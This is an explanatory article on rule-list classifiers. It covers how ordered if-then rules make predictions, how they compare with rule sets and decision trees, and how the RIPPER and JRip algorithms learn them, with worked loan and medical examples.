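# Rule-list classifiers: how ordered if-then rules predict, how they are learned, and how far they explain themselves

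## What a rule list is and how it makes a prediction

A rule list is a classifier made up of if-then rules in a fixed order. A classifier is a procedure that takes the description of a case, such as a loan application or a patient's record, and returns one of a fixed number of classes, such as "grant" or "refuse". To classify a case, one goes down the rules from the top and stops at the first whose if-part is true of the case. The then-part of that rule is the prediction. The last rule has no if-part and applies to every case that no earlier rule matches. Rule lists are often called "decision lists" in the literature.

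In machine learning, a program learns the rules from training data, a collection of past cases with their correct classes. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) describes the two main approaches to understanding a machine-learning model. One is to use a transparent model, which a person can read and follow directly. The other is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model's predictions after training, often because nobody can read the model itself. Rule lists can be used in both approaches. A rule list is transparent, so it can be the model that makes the decisions, and it can also be a surrogate, a simple model that imitates another model's predictions.

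### The parts of a rule

A case is a set of features, such as income, debt and number of missed payments. A condition is a test on one feature, such as "income is at least 40,000". The test compares a numerical feature with a threshold, or checks whether a categorical feature, such as type of employer, has a particular value. The antecedent is the if-part of a rule and consists of one or more conditions that must all hold. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from collections of decision trees, describes an antecedent as enclosing a region of the space of all possible cases. The rule matches every case inside that region. With two numerical features, the region is a rectangle, possibly open on some sides.

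A rule covers a case when its whole antecedent holds for that case. The rule's coverage is the set of all cases it covers, regardless of where the rule is in the list. The rule that fires for a case is the first one in the list that covers it.

The default rule comes last and has no conditions, so it decides every case that no earlier rule matched. Learning programs differ slightly in how they choose its class. Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, use the most common class in all the training data, while *RCProb* uses the most common class among the cases that the other rules leave uncovered. The two methods can give different classes because the uncovered cases may have a different mix of classes from the full training data.

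Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, gave the formal definition, for features that are simply true or false and for two classes, 0 and 1. A decision list is a sequence of pairs

(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)

where each f is an antecedent, each v is a class, and the last antecedent fᵣ is the constant "true". For a case x, the prediction L(x) is vⱼ, where j is the smallest index for which fⱼ(x) is true. Such a j always exists because the last antecedent is always true. Every possible case therefore gets one prediction and only one, including cases unlike anything in the training data. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, still use essentially the same definition. More than two classes require no change except more labels.

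### A list for 200 loan applications

Suppose a lender has 200 old applications and knows which decision would have been right for each. The list below is an invented example.

| Rule | Cases it decides | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If missed payments are 2 or more, refuse | 40 | 34 |
| 2. Else if income is at least 40,000 and debt is under 10,000, grant | 90 | 84 |
| 3. Else if the job has lasted under a year, refuse | 30 | 18 |
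| Default. Else grant | 40 | 32 |
| Total | 200 | 168 |

Suppose an applicant has no missed payments, an income of 30,000, a debt of 2,000 and a job that began six months ago. Rule 1 fails because there are no missed payments. Rule 2 fails because it requires both a low enough debt and a high enough income, and the applicant's income is too low. Rule 3 holds, so the prediction is "refuse" and the search stops. If the job had begun three years ago, rule 3 would also have failed and the default prediction, "grant", would have applied.

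The list is right on 168 of the 200 applications, or 84 per cent, but accuracy varies by rule. It is 93 per cent for rule 2, 85 per cent for rule 1, 80 per cent for the default, and only 60 per cent for rule 3. An applicant rejected under rule 3 therefore has much better grounds for asking the lender to look again than one rejected under rule 1.

In the table, 134 applications deserved a loan: 6 that rule 1 wrongly refused, 84 that rule 2 rightly granted, 12 that rule 3 wrongly refused and 32 that the default rightly granted. A lender who granted every application would therefore be right 134 times, 34 fewer than the list's 168. Rule 3 accounts for only 6 of those 34. Without it, its 30 cases would fall through to the default, which would be right on 12 of them instead of 18, and the list's total would drop to 162.

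The same calculation does not work for rule 1. Without rule 1, its 40 cases would go to rule 2, rule 3 or the default depending on their incomes, debts and jobs, which the table does not show. The table counts the cases each rule decides, not all the cases it covers. The two numbers are equal for rule 1 because it comes first. Rule 3 decides 30 cases but may cover many more, since some people in new jobs also have missed payments or a good income and are decided by an earlier rule.

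To follow a rule list by hand, a reader also needs to know how to treat missing values, a convention the list itself does not include. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, the paper that introduced the rule learner RIPPER, makes every test on a missing value fail. Clark and Niblett instead replace a missing value with the most common one in the training data. Under Cohen's convention, an applicant with no payment record, like one with a spotless record, does not meet the condition of rule 1 and may then get a loan under rule 2.

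### What must be true for a rule to fire

The word "else" means that rule 3 applies only to applicants who match neither rule 1 nor rule 2, so the list does not deny loans to everyone in a new job. An applicant who started work last month but has no missed payments, an income of 60,000 and no debt gets the loan because rule 2 applies first.

The effective condition of a rule is its antecedent together with the failure of every earlier antecedent. Writing A₁, A₂ and so on for the antecedents in order, the effective condition of rule j is

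Aⱼ and not A₁ and not A₂ and … and not Aⱼ₋₁.

Rule 3 of the loan list fires when an applicant has fewer than 2 missed payments, has an income under 40,000 or debt of at least 10,000 (or both), and has held the job for under a year. The "or" appears because rule 2 requires two conditions and fails if either is false. Rule 3 therefore states only one condition, but its effective condition involves four features. The default rule states no conditions, but it fires only when an applicant has fewer than 2 missed payments, fails at least one of the two conditions in rule 2, and has held the job for a year or more.

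A rule's effective condition gets longer further down the list, because each earlier antecedent adds one bracket to the formula. Its length grows in step with the number of conditions above, but much faster if a reader rewrites it as plain "and" statements without any "or". An antecedent with two conditions can fail in two ways, and these multiply across rules, so after ten such rules the eleventh can fire under up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate combinations. In practice, many of these contradict each other or collapse together when the rules share features, so the actual number can be lower.

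Clark and Boswell, in *Rule Induction with CN2*, illustrate the difficulty with a list that begins "if feathers = yes then class = bird" and continues "else if legs = two then class = human". The second rule is false on its own, since birds also have two legs. They consider this a significant disadvantage of ordered rules, because experts generally have to validate learned rules before anyone uses them, and an expert cannot judge a rule far down a long list without considering all the rules above it.

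An easier way to read a rule list, which goes back to Rivest, is as a general pattern with exceptions, where the later items hold the general pattern and the earlier items hold the exceptions. Read from the bottom up, the loan list becomes a fairly natural policy that can be stated in full in one sentence. The lender normally grants loans, but not to people in their first year in a job, unless they have a good income and little debt; and nobody with two or more missed payments gets one. A list of fifteen rules might not read as naturally.

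A rule's effective condition is everything that must be true of a case for the rule to fire. Less may be enough to guarantee the prediction, because a case that doesn't match one "refuse" rule may match another.

### When order matters

Changing only the order of the rules can change the prediction. For an applicant with 3 missed payments, an income of 50,000 and a debt of 5,000, rule 1 applies and the list predicts "refuse". If rules 1 and 2 were swapped, the test of income and debt would come first, and because the applicant meets it, the list would predict "grant".

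Exchanging the two rules changes the result only for applicants who satisfy both antecedents, meaning those with two or more missed payments who also have the good income and low debt. In either order, an applicant who satisfies just one antecedent matches the same rule, and an applicant who satisfies neither goes on to rule 3. The data can include at most 40 applicants who satisfy both, since rule 1 covers only 40 applications.

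Swapping two neighbouring rules that predict the same class never changes a prediction. Suppose the lender adds a rule directly after rule 1: "else if the applicant is bankrupt, refuse". If an applicant who reaches this pair satisfies at least one of the two antecedents, the prediction is "refuse" whichever rule comes first. An applicant who satisfies neither passes on to the same remaining rules. The swap can still change which rule fires, and hence the counts beside each rule.

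Swapping two rules that make the same prediction can change the list's predictions if the rules are not neighbours. Rules 1 and 3 of the loan list both predict "refuse", but rule 2, between them, predicts "grant". An applicant with no missed payments, an income of 50,000, a debt of 5,000 and a job held for six months matches rule 2 first and gets the loan. If rules 1 and 3 are swapped, the same applicant matches the job rule first and is refused.

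A list that Aïvodji and colleagues learned from real data shows both effects. The data are the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, and the task is to predict whether a person's salary is high or low. In order, the rules are:

- capital gain of at least 5,119: high
- single: low
- private employer and a bachelor's degree: high
- master's degree or doctorate: high
- capital loss between 1,882 and 1,978: high
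- otherwise: low

The three rules just before the default all predict "high", so they can go in any order among themselves without changing the classifier's predictions. Moving the rule about single people can change a prediction. In its current position, it gives "low" to a single person with a doctorate and no large capital gain. If it came after the rule on higher degrees, that person would match the higher-degree rule first and get "high".

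Some learning programs produce lists in which order matters less than it appears to. RIPPER ranks the classes from rarest to most common and learns all the rules for one class before moving to the next, with the most common class as the default. The rules for each class form a block, and their order within the block doesn't affect predictions. With only two classes, there is a single block, so the order of the rules above the default has no effect. Cohen therefore describes a two-class result as a formula in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "and" statements.

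The loan list, which alternates between "refuse" and "grant", does not have that shape, but it is easy to rewrite:

- if missed payments are 2 or more, refuse
- else if the job has lasted under a year and income is under 40,000, refuse
- else if the job has lasted under a year and debt is at least 10,000, refuse
- else grant

This version makes the same prediction as the original for every possible applicant. It has five conditions instead of four, but each "refuse" rule is now true when read alone. However, it no longer has a separate rule for the 90 applicants with good income and low debt. The default now decides them along with the 40 it decided before, so a reader can no longer see that the prediction for those 90 was right 93 per cent of the time.

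### Rule lists and rule sets

A rule set, or decision set, is an unordered collection of if-then rules. Its appeal is that each rule is supposed to be readable on its own, with no "else" in front of it. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) describes two problems that arise without an order. Rules that predict different classes may apply to the same case, and some cases may match no rule.

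Both problems occur if we ignore the order of the three loan rules and drop the default. For the applicant with 3 missed payments, an income of 50,000 and a debt of 5,000, one rule gives "refuse" and another gives "grant". For an applicant with a clean record, an income of 30,000 and five years in the same job, no rule applies, so there is no prediction. A default rule closes such gaps in a set, as it does in a list, but resolving conflicts requires another mechanism.

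Clark and Boswell attach to each rule the number of training cases of each class that it covers, and when rules conflict they add up the counts. In their example, an animal is large, beaked, two-legged, feathered and unable to fly. A rule about feathers and two legs covers 13 birds and no elephants, a rule about large animals that do not fly covers 2 birds and 10 elephants, and a rule about beaks covers 20 birds and no elephants. The total is 35 birds to 10 elephants, so the prediction is "bird". This is sensible, but because the rules vote, no single rule accounts for the prediction. *RCProb* describes a similar scheme in which every matching rule contributes a set of class probabilities. On twelve datasets, Clark and Boswell found their unordered rules on average 2 percentage points more accurate than their ordered ones, with about twice as many rules.

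Another way to prevent conflict is to have all the rules predict one class and the default predict the other. Ordyniak and colleagues define decision sets for two classes this way. The rewritten loan list above has this form, so removing "else" from its "refuse" rules does not change its predictions.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, tested how often rules can conflict in sets learned by two software packages, Orange and Boomer. They took every pair of rules with different predictions and used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to check whether any possible case satisfies both antecedents. About half of the pairs could conflict in the Orange sets, which had 175 rules on average, and 99 per cent could in the Boomer sets.

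These figures need care because the solver looks for any *possible* case, however rare, and two rules that test different features can almost always hold together. Rules 1 and 2 of the loan list are such a pair. Boomer also relies on overlap by design, because it uses boosting, which adds up the scores of many rules to gain accuracy. Still, the measurements show that ordinary software for learning rule sets does not produce rules that one can read in isolation. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no rigorous method that guaranteed a rule set free of both conflicts and gaps.

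The rules in a list can overlap as much as those in a set, but the earliest matching rule makes the prediction, so no conflict arises. This makes the effective conditions of later rules longer, since each applies only when no earlier rule does. Clark and Niblett, whose program produces lists, found that both forms have a drawback for comprehensibility. Unordered rules need an extra mechanism that prevents them from being read strictly as logic, while an ordered rule depends on the rules before it.

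### Rule lists and decision trees

A decision tree is a branching series of tests that starts at the root. Each test checks one feature, and the result determines which branch to follow. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. Every case follows exactly one path, so no case gets conflicting predictions or goes without one, and the leaves need no order.

A rule list is also a series of tests, but one of the two outcomes always ends the search. Rivest puts the contrast this way: lists have the simpler structure, and trees have the simpler test at each step. A tree tests one feature at a time, while a rule can test several at once. Translating the loan list directly into a tree shows the difference:

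```
missed payments 2 or more?
  yes: refuse
  no:  income at least 40,000?
         yes: debt under 10,000?
                yes: grant
                no:  job under a year?
                       yes: refuse
                       no:  grant
         no:  job under a year?
                yes: refuse
                no:  grant
```

The tree has six leaves, while the list has four rules. The job test appears twice in the tree because there are two ways to fail rule 2, each with its own branch. Putting the job test right after the missed-payments test reduces the tree to five leaves, with no repeated tests. Both trees are four levels deep.

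Rivest proved that, for any k smaller than the number of features, rule lists with at most k conditions per rule can express every true-or-false function that decision trees of depth k can express, and some that those trees cannot.

To convert a decision tree of depth k into a rule list, we write one rule for each leaf that predicts 1, using the tests along the path to that leaf as the rule's conditions. No path has more than k tests, so no rule has more than k conditions. A default rule at the end predicts 0. For example, a tree of depth 2 might test feature a at the root, then b if a is true or c if a is false, and predict 1 whenever the second test succeeds. The equivalent rule list is: if a and b, then 1; else if not a and c, then 1; else 0.

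The loan list is an example for the second half, with each of its conditions treated as a true-or-false feature. Its rules have at most two conditions each. The list gives "grant" for an applicant with no missed payments, an income of 50,000, a debt of 5,000 and a job of six months. Any one of three changes would turn the prediction to "refuse": raising the missed payments to 3, lowering the income to 30,000, or raising the debt to 20,000. With either of the last two changes, rule 2 fails and rule 3 holds. Any tree that agrees with the list must therefore test all three facts on the path this applicant follows, because a tree that skipped one would give the same answer after that fact changed. So no tree of depth 2 can match this list.

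The gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A rule list can do this with ten one-condition rules and a default. A tree has to test all ten signs before approving an applicant who has none, so it needs depth 10.

Rivest's theorem concerns the depth of the tree and the width of the widest rule, and it sets no limit on the number of rules. In the example of the ten signs, the tree of depth 10 is the list drawn as a tree, and both have ten tests and eleven outcomes. Aïvodji and colleagues infer from Rivest's result that rule lists allow more compact models and are therefore more interpretable. That may often be so, but it does not follow from the theorem, which does not address total size.

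Greater expressive power does not imply better predictions either. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compares trees with lists in a setting where a readable model decides the cases it can and passes the rest to a black box, a model that nobody can read. The comparison uses 13 datasets with 10 random splits each, and the trees and lists are matched on the share of cases they decide themselves. There was no evidence of a difference when both were carefully tuned. The averages favoured the trees, but this was due to small datasets with large margins of error, and the gap never exceeded 0.4 percentage points on the three largest datasets.

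Rivest's paper also contains a theorem that lists with at most k conditions per rule can represent every function that either of two standard kinds of logical formula can, and some that neither can. The two kinds are an "or" of "and" statements and an "and" of "or" statements, each with at most k conditions per statement. One step in Rivest's proof was wrong. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, gave a counterexample to that step and proved a stronger result. With more than two features, there are lists with only two conditions per rule that neither kind of formula can match unless some of its statements involve every feature. The result about trees does not depend on the faulty step.

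### Where rule lists come from

Rivest defined the model class in 1987, and his main concern was whether a program could learn it efficiently. His simple procedure finds an antecedent for which all the covered training cases have the same class, makes it the next rule, removes those cases, and repeats. This requires data without errors, and he left learning from noisy examples as an open problem. Clark and Niblett designed CN2, published in 1989, for noisy data. It produces ordered lists, an idea they credit to Rivest, and accepts rules that are right most of the time if a statistical test indicates that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The method of learning one rule at a time and removing the cases it covers is older than either. Fürnkranz (1997), in *Pruning Algorithms for Rule Learning*, traces it to Michalski's AQ family of programs, whose basic algorithm dates from 1969.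 Fürnkranz and Widmer (1994), in *Incremental Reduced Error Pruning*, proposed IREP as a much faster way to handle noise. It simplifies each rule as soon as it has learned it, whereas earlier methods built a whole overgrown set of rules before cutting it back. Cohen tested IREP in 1995, found it very fast but often less accurate than established methods, and modified it into RIPPER.

Rule lists had existed for eight years when Cohen introduced RIPPER, though he writes of "rule sets" throughout and does not cite Rivest's paper. He contributed a way to learn such rules quickly from large, noisy datasets, with error rates competitive with those of the best rule learner he compared it with.

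## How RIPPER learns its rules

RIPPER follows the older method of learning one rule at a time and removing the cases each rule covers. A positive is a training case of the class the rules are meant to predict, and a negative is any other training case. If the rules are meant to predict refusal, the 200 loan applications contain 66 positives and 134 negatives.

The main difficulty is noise, meaning errors and flukes in the data. A program that keeps adding rules until it gets every training case right will end up with many rules that fit only the noise, which is called overfitting. Before IREP, the usual remedy was reduced error pruning. The program learned a complete, overgrown set of rules from two-thirds of the data, then deleted conditions and rules for as long as accuracy on the remaining third did not fall. Fürnkranz explains why this is slow. If a fixed share of the n training cases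 is noisy, the number of rules in the overgrown set is proportional to n. At each step the program compares about n possible deletions, each comparison takes about n² operations, and it takes about n steps to reach a sensible size. The running time therefore grows as n⁴, so doubling the data multiplies it by 16.

IREP avoids this by pruning each rule immediately, and under the same assumptions its running time grows only as n log² n. Fürnkranz compared the methods on 1,000 positions from a chess endgame, about a tenth of them deliberately mislabelled. Reduced error pruning took about 25,000 seconds and reached 98.0 per cent accuracy, while IREP took 115 seconds and reached 99.6 per cent.

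Early pruning also has an advantage specific to rules. Deleting a condition makes a rule cover more cases. If the program prunes only at the end, it has already learned the later rules from data that included those extra cases, so the later rules may no longer be the best ones for the cases that remain. Decision trees do not have this problem, since pruning one branch leaves the neighbouring branches unchanged.

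RIPPER keeps IREP's scheme but replaces its pruning measure and stopping rule, and adds a final pass that revises the finished rules.

### Growing a rule

For each new rule, RIPPER randomly splits the cases that no earlier rule covers into a growing set (two-thirds) and a pruning set (one-third). With 200 loan applications, the first rule would have about 133 cases for growing and 67 for pruning. If that rule covered 40 applications, RIPPER would split the remaining 160 again for the second rule.

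A rule starts with no conditions, so it covers every example. RIPPER then tries every condition it could add. For a categorical feature, it tries each possible value. For a numerical feature, it tries "at least" and "at most" with every value in the training data as the threshold. It adds the condition with the highest information gain and repeats until the rule covers no negative examples in the growing set.

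This measure of gain comes from FOIL, a program that Quinlan (1990) introduced in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*. FOIL learns relations, such as which points in a network one can reach from which others, and Cohen adapted its search to ordinary features. The measure starts from the information in the message "this case is positive". If a share s of the covered cases is positive, the message carries −log₂ s bits. That is 1 bit when half the cases are positive and 0 bits when all of them are, because then the message is no news. A useful condition lowers this number for many positives at once. If a rule covers p₀ positives and n₀ negatives before the new condition, and p₁ and n₁ after it, then

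gain = p₁ × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))].

Suppose a rule covers 100 positives and 100 negatives. One condition would keep 80 positives and 20 negatives. This raises the share of positives from 0.5 to 0.8, which is worth 0.68 bits for each of the 80 positives, so the gain is about 54. Another condition would keep 30 positives and no negatives. This is worth a full bit for each positive, so the gain is 30. RIPPER adds the first condition and relies on later ones to remove the remaining 20 negatives. Next, a condition that keeps 60 positives and 2 negatives would gain about 16, and one that keeps 40 positives and no negatives would gain about 13, so RIPPER again chooses the broader condition.

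A condition that lowers the share of positives has a negative gain. The formula uses only counts, so a condition that makes sense to a lender gets the same gain as one that fits by accident, if their counts are the same.

### Pruning the rule

A rule grows until it covers no negatives, so its last conditions may well exclude only a few mislabelled cases. RIPPER therefore checks the rule on the pruning set, which it did not use to choose the conditions. It tries deleting the last condition, the last two, and so on, and keeps the version with the best score. Fürnkranz and Widmer's original program could delete only one final condition at a time.

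IREP's score for a rule was

(p + (N − n)) / (P + N),

where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives in the pruning set, and p and n are the numbers that the rule covers. This is the accuracy of a classifier that consists of that one rule. It counts the positives that the rule catches and the negatives that it leaves alone. Fürnkranz chose it partly so that the comparison with reduced error pruning, which also uses accuracy, would be fair.

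Cohen showed with an example that this score can give strange results. One rule covers 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and another covers 1,000 positives and 1 negative. Since P and N are the same for both, only p − n affects the ranking. It is 1,000 for the first rule and 999 for the second, so IREP's score puts the rule that is wrong a third of the time ahead of the rule that is almost never wrong. Cohen replaced the score with

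(p − n) / (p + n),

which is 0.33 for the first rule and 0.998 for the second.

The old score is flawed because it counts every positive that a rule misses as an error, even though a later rule could still cover it. Covering a negative is a more lasting mistake, because the program then removes that example from the data and no later rule can correct its prediction.

The flaw also explains a puzzle in Cohen's tests of IREP. He gave it noise-free cases with a simple pattern, in which a case is positive if a and b are true, or a and c, or a, d and e. IREP's error rate was 9.5 per cent with 100 cases and still 9.5 per cent with 100,000. A short calculation shows where that figure comes from. Five true-or-false features give 32 equally likely combinations, of which 13 are positive. All 13 have a true, and so do 3 of the 19 negatives. Growing a rule by FOIL's gain gives "a and b" (or, equally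 well, "a and c"), which covers 8 positives and no negatives. The pruning step then compares it with "a" alone:

| Rule | Positives covered | Negatives covered | IREP's score | Cohen's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 13 | 3 | 29/32 = 0.91 | 10/16 = 0.63 |
| a and b | 8 | 0 | 27/32 = 0.84 | 8/8 = 1 |

Under IREP's score, the program deletes b and keeps the rule "if a, then positive". No positives remain, so it stops with a rule that is wrong on 3 of the 32 combinations, or 9.4 per cent. More data cannot lower this error rate, because the counts stay in the same proportions. With Cohen's score, the program keeps "a and b" and continues looking for the rest of the pattern.

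Cohen's score, (p − n)/(p + n), ranks rules purely by the share of covered cases that are positive, regardless of how many cases they cover. Weka's *Class JRip*, the documentation for the version of RIPPER in the machine-learning package Weka, notes that the score equals 2p/(p + n) − 1. A rule that covers 5 positives and no negatives scores 1, slightly more than a rule that covers 1,000 positives and 1 negative. JRip reduces this problem by using (p + 1)/(p + n + 2) instead, which pulls the scores of rules with little evidence towards one half. The first rule then scores 0.86 and the second 0.998.

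### When to stop adding rules

After pruning a rule, the program adds it to the list, removes the positive and negative cases it covers, and starts on the next rule. Cohen's version of IREP stopped as soon as it produced a rule that was wrong on more than half of the pruning cases it covered. Cohen found that this often ended the search too early, especially when the pattern consisted of many rules that each covered few cases.

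Suppose a rule is right 70 per cent of the time, but only 5 cases in the pruning set match it. The chance that at least 3 of those 5 are negatives is about 16 per cent. If a pattern needs ten such rules and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks bad enough to end the search is about 83 per cent.

RIPPER uses description length instead. This is the total number of bits in a message that tells a receiver the class of every training case, when the receiver already knows the cases' features. The message contains the rules, followed by corrections for the cases that the rules get wrong. Adding a rule lengthens the list of rules and, if the rule is any good, shortens the corrections.

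The code rests on a formula for the cost of picking out k items from a known collection of n:

S(n, k, p) = k log₂(1/p) + (n − k) log₂(1/(1 − p)),

where p is a proportion that the receiver already knows. To send a rule with k conditions, chosen from n possible ones, the sender uses p = k/n and adds a few bits to state k itself. Cohen halves the cost of the rules, because features often overlap in what they measure and the formula would otherwise overstate the cost.

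Rule 3 of the loan list, about jobs held for under a year, has one condition. If there are 50 possible conditions, specifying this one takes about 7 bits, or 3.5 after halving, plus a little for the number of conditions, k. The rule reduces the list's errors from 38 to 32 out of 200. In a simplified code that treats all errors alike, picking out 38 cases from 200 takes about 140 bits, and 32 cases about 127. The rule is worth having because it takes about 4 bits to describe and shortens the description of the errors by about 13.

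RIPPER calculates the total after each new rule. It stops when the total is more than 64 bits above the smallest total so far, or when no positives are left. The 64-bit allowance lets the search continue past a few rules that do not reduce the total, in case a better one follows. Cohen chose this setting for his experiments rather than deriving it from theory, but later versions have kept it, including JRip and the pseudocode in *Rule Learning by Modularity* (2022). After the search stops, RIPPER goes through the rules from last to first and deletes those whose removal reduces the total. This removes most of the unhelpful rules that the allowance let in.

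### The optimisation pass

When RIPPER grows its first rule, it has no information about the rules that will follow. By the end, other rules may cover some of the same cases, and a narrower or entirely different first rule might fit better. IREP never goes back to check. RIPPER does so once it has a full set, taking the rules in the order in which it learned them and building two alternatives to each:

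- The replacement is a new rule, grown from nothing.
- The revision starts from the existing rule and adds further conditions.

RIPPER prunes each alternative to minimise the error of the whole rule set on the pruning data, with the alternative replacing the old rule. Accuracy was a poor measure for a single rule in the first stage, but it is suitable here because the other rules can already cover the positives that this one misses.

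RIPPER then compares the original rule, the replacement and the revision. It puts each into the rule set in turn, deletes any rules that now make the description longer, and keeps the version that gives the shortest total description. After going through all the rules, it learns additional ones for any positive examples still uncovered. The pass can run more than once, and Cohen calls the version with two passes RIPPER2.

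The pass makes the rule list shorter as well as more accurate. In *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner*, Cohen and Singer (1999) ran RIPPER with and without the pass on 32 problems and found that it reduced the average number of rules from 8.1 to 6.0. C4.5rules, the main rival in Cohen's 1995 tests, averaged 22.1 rules on the same problems.

### Several classes

The steps so far separate one class from everything else. For more than two classes, RIPPER repeats them, starting with the rarest class and leaving the commonest as the default. Suppose a hospital has records of 50 severe, 200 moderate and 750 mild cases of an illness. RIPPER first learns rules that separate the severe cases from the other 950. It removes every case that those rules cover, including any moderate or mild ones they cover by mistake, and then learns rules that separate moderate from mild. It learns no rules for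 mild cases. A simplified result might be:

- if oxygen saturation is under 90 per cent, severe
- else if temperature is at least 39 degrees, moderate
- else mild

A patient with low oxygen and a high fever gets "severe", but would get "moderate" if the temperature rule came first. The order of the blocks therefore matters when there are three or more classes. The temperature rule is also unreliable for patients with low oxygen, because RIPPER removed them from the training data before learning it.

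With two classes, RIPPER learns rules only for the rarer class and predicts the other by default. The output is logically a rule set with a default, so a reader can take each rule on its own as a sufficient condition for predicting the rarer class. A rule's accuracy can't be read on its own in this way if it was measured during learning on only the cases that earlier rules had not covered. A second rule that was right on 90 per cent of the remaining cases it matched may be right more or less often among all the cases that match it.

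This design also prevents RIPPER from producing the original loan list, which has rules for both classes. Since refusals are the rarer class, RIPPER would learn rules for refusing and leave "grant" as the default. If most of the old applications had deserved refusal, it would learn rules for granting instead. The rarer class in the data gets the explicit rules, whether or not people will want that outcome explained.

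### The tests of 1995

Cohen tested each stage of the design on 37 problems, which ranged from 57 labour negotiations to 5,000 DNA sequences and included 13 text classification tasks. He mainly compared the results with those of C4.5rules, Quinlan's established program, which grows a decision tree, turns its branches into rules, and then simplifies them. For each problem, Cohen divided the new program's error rate by that of C4.5rules, so a ratio under 1 means the new program made fewer errors.

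| Program | Wins, losses and ties against C4.5rules | Average error ratio | Average without the mushroom data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREP | 11, 23, 3 | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| IREP2 | 11, 25, 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| IREP* (new pruning score and stopping rule) | 16, 21, 0 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| RIPPER (one optimisation pass) | 20, 15, 2 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| RIPPER2 (two passes) | 21, 15, 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last column is the better guide because it leaves out the mushroom dataset, where error rates are so close to zero that the ratios become extreme. IREP's error rate there was 3.1 per cent, against 0.2 per cent for C4.5rules, and including the dataset raises IREP's average ratio from 1.13 to 1.51.

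IREP did poorly on these problems. Cohen also ran a version of FOIL with no pruning, which overfits the data. Its average ratio, leaving out the mushroom problem, was 1.17. Pruning had made IREP fast, but hardly more accurate than this version of FOIL, which made no attempt to deal with noise.

The IREP2 row helps show which change mattered. IREP2, a variant by Fürnkranz and Widmer, scores rules by p/(p + n) and stops when a rule is wrong more than half the time. That score ranks rules in the same order as Cohen's, so IREP2 is in effect IREP with the new pruning score and the old stopping rule. Without the mushroom data, it did no better than IREP. The improvement to 1.06 came only when Cohen combined the new score with the new stopping rule. One likely reason is that the new score keeps rules narrower, so the program needs more of them. A stopping rule that tends to end the search early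 would then do more harm.

RIPPER2 was about as accurate as C4.5rules on this evidence. The difference between its 21 wins and 15 losses is not statistically significant, and its error rate was on average only 0.1 percentage points lower. It did better on larger datasets. The ratio of its error rate to that of C4.5rules averaged 0.94 on datasets with more than 150 cases and 1.05 on smaller ones.

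Cohen designed the improvements after seeing IREP's results on these 37 problems and then measured them on the same problems, which tends to make a method look better than it is. The later experiment by Cohen and Singer offers a partial check, because 16 of its 32 problems came from the 1995 collection and nearly all of the others were new. The optimisation pass reduced the average error from 16.7 to 15.7 per cent on the 16 old problems, but only from 17.83 to 17.75 per cent on the other 16. The pass may therefore improve accuracy less than it appeared to in 1995. RIPPER as a whole held up better on the other 16 problems, where its average error was slightly below the 17.97 per cent of C4.5rules.

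RIPPER's clear advantage was speed. Cohen timed the programs on artificial data with 20 per cent noise and up to 500,000 cases. IREP handled the largest dataset in about 7 minutes of processor time and RIPPER2 in 61 minutes. Cohen estimated that C4.5rules would have needed about 79 years, extrapolating from smaller runs in which its running time grew roughly as the cube of the number of cases.

Cohen attributes the difference to where each program starts. C4.5rules begins with a decision tree that, on noisy data, grows in proportion to the number of cases, so the program has to make many deletions to reach a rule set of reasonable size. RIPPER starts with a small set of rules and makes limited changes to it. The tree learner, C4.5, was about as fast as IREP, so the 79 years come from turning a large tree into rules, not from learning from noisy data in general. By 1999, Quinlan's commercial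 successor to C4.5rules was usually faster than RIPPER on the three large datasets that Cohen and Singer timed.

### JRip

Many comparisons that name "RIPPER" use JRip, Weka's implementation of it. For example, *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) uses JRip to learn rules that explain other models. The default settings listed in Weka are close to Cohen's. JRip holds out one third of the data for pruning and makes two optimisation passes, as RIPPER2 does.

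Apart from the smoothed pruning score, the most important difference between JRip and RIPPER is the stopping rule. JRip applies the 64-bit test, but by default it also stops when a rule's error rate reaches 50 per cent. Users can switch off this second test, which is essentially the one Cohen dropped because it ended the search too soon. JRip also avoids two bugs in Cohen's original program that slightly affected the size and accuracy of its results. RIPPER's rarest-first order is undefined when two classes are equally common, so the two programs can give different lists, particularly on data with many small classes. In Weka's comparison, the programs were "quite comparable" in accuracy, size and running time. JRip's results are therefore reasonable evidence about RIPPER, though small differences between published figures may come from the software.

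### What a greedy search does not guarantee

RIPPER is a greedy method, meaning that it takes the option that looks best at each step. Quinlan warned in 1990 that any such method can make choices that are best locally but bad overall. Suppose a case is positive when exactly one of two facts, a and b, is true, and all four combinations are equally common. The rules "a and not b" and "b and not a" describe this perfectly. But a alone keeps half of the positives and half of the negatives, so its gain is zero, and the same is true of b. RIPPER will instead start with an irrelevant feature if one happens to have a slightly positive gain in the growing set. It may still reach the right rules, but only by luck.

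The optimisation pass repairs some poor choices, but it changes one rule at a time and uses the same greedy search to build the alternatives. RIPPER is therefore not guaranteed to find the most accurate list of a given length or the shortest list of a given accuracy, and it gives no estimate of how far its result is from the best. Its measures of quality are also rules of thumb. Cohen and Singer later called those that guide growing and pruning "ad hoc" and replaced them with measures derived from boosting theory.

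RIPPER can learn different lists from the same data. It divides the data at random before growing each rule, and a different division can lead to a different first condition, which changes the cases left for every later rule. JRip uses a fixed random seed by default, so repeated runs on the same data agree, but a different seed can produce different rules. Anyone reading a learned list as a description of how loans or illnesses work should therefore run the program with several seeds and see which rules recur.

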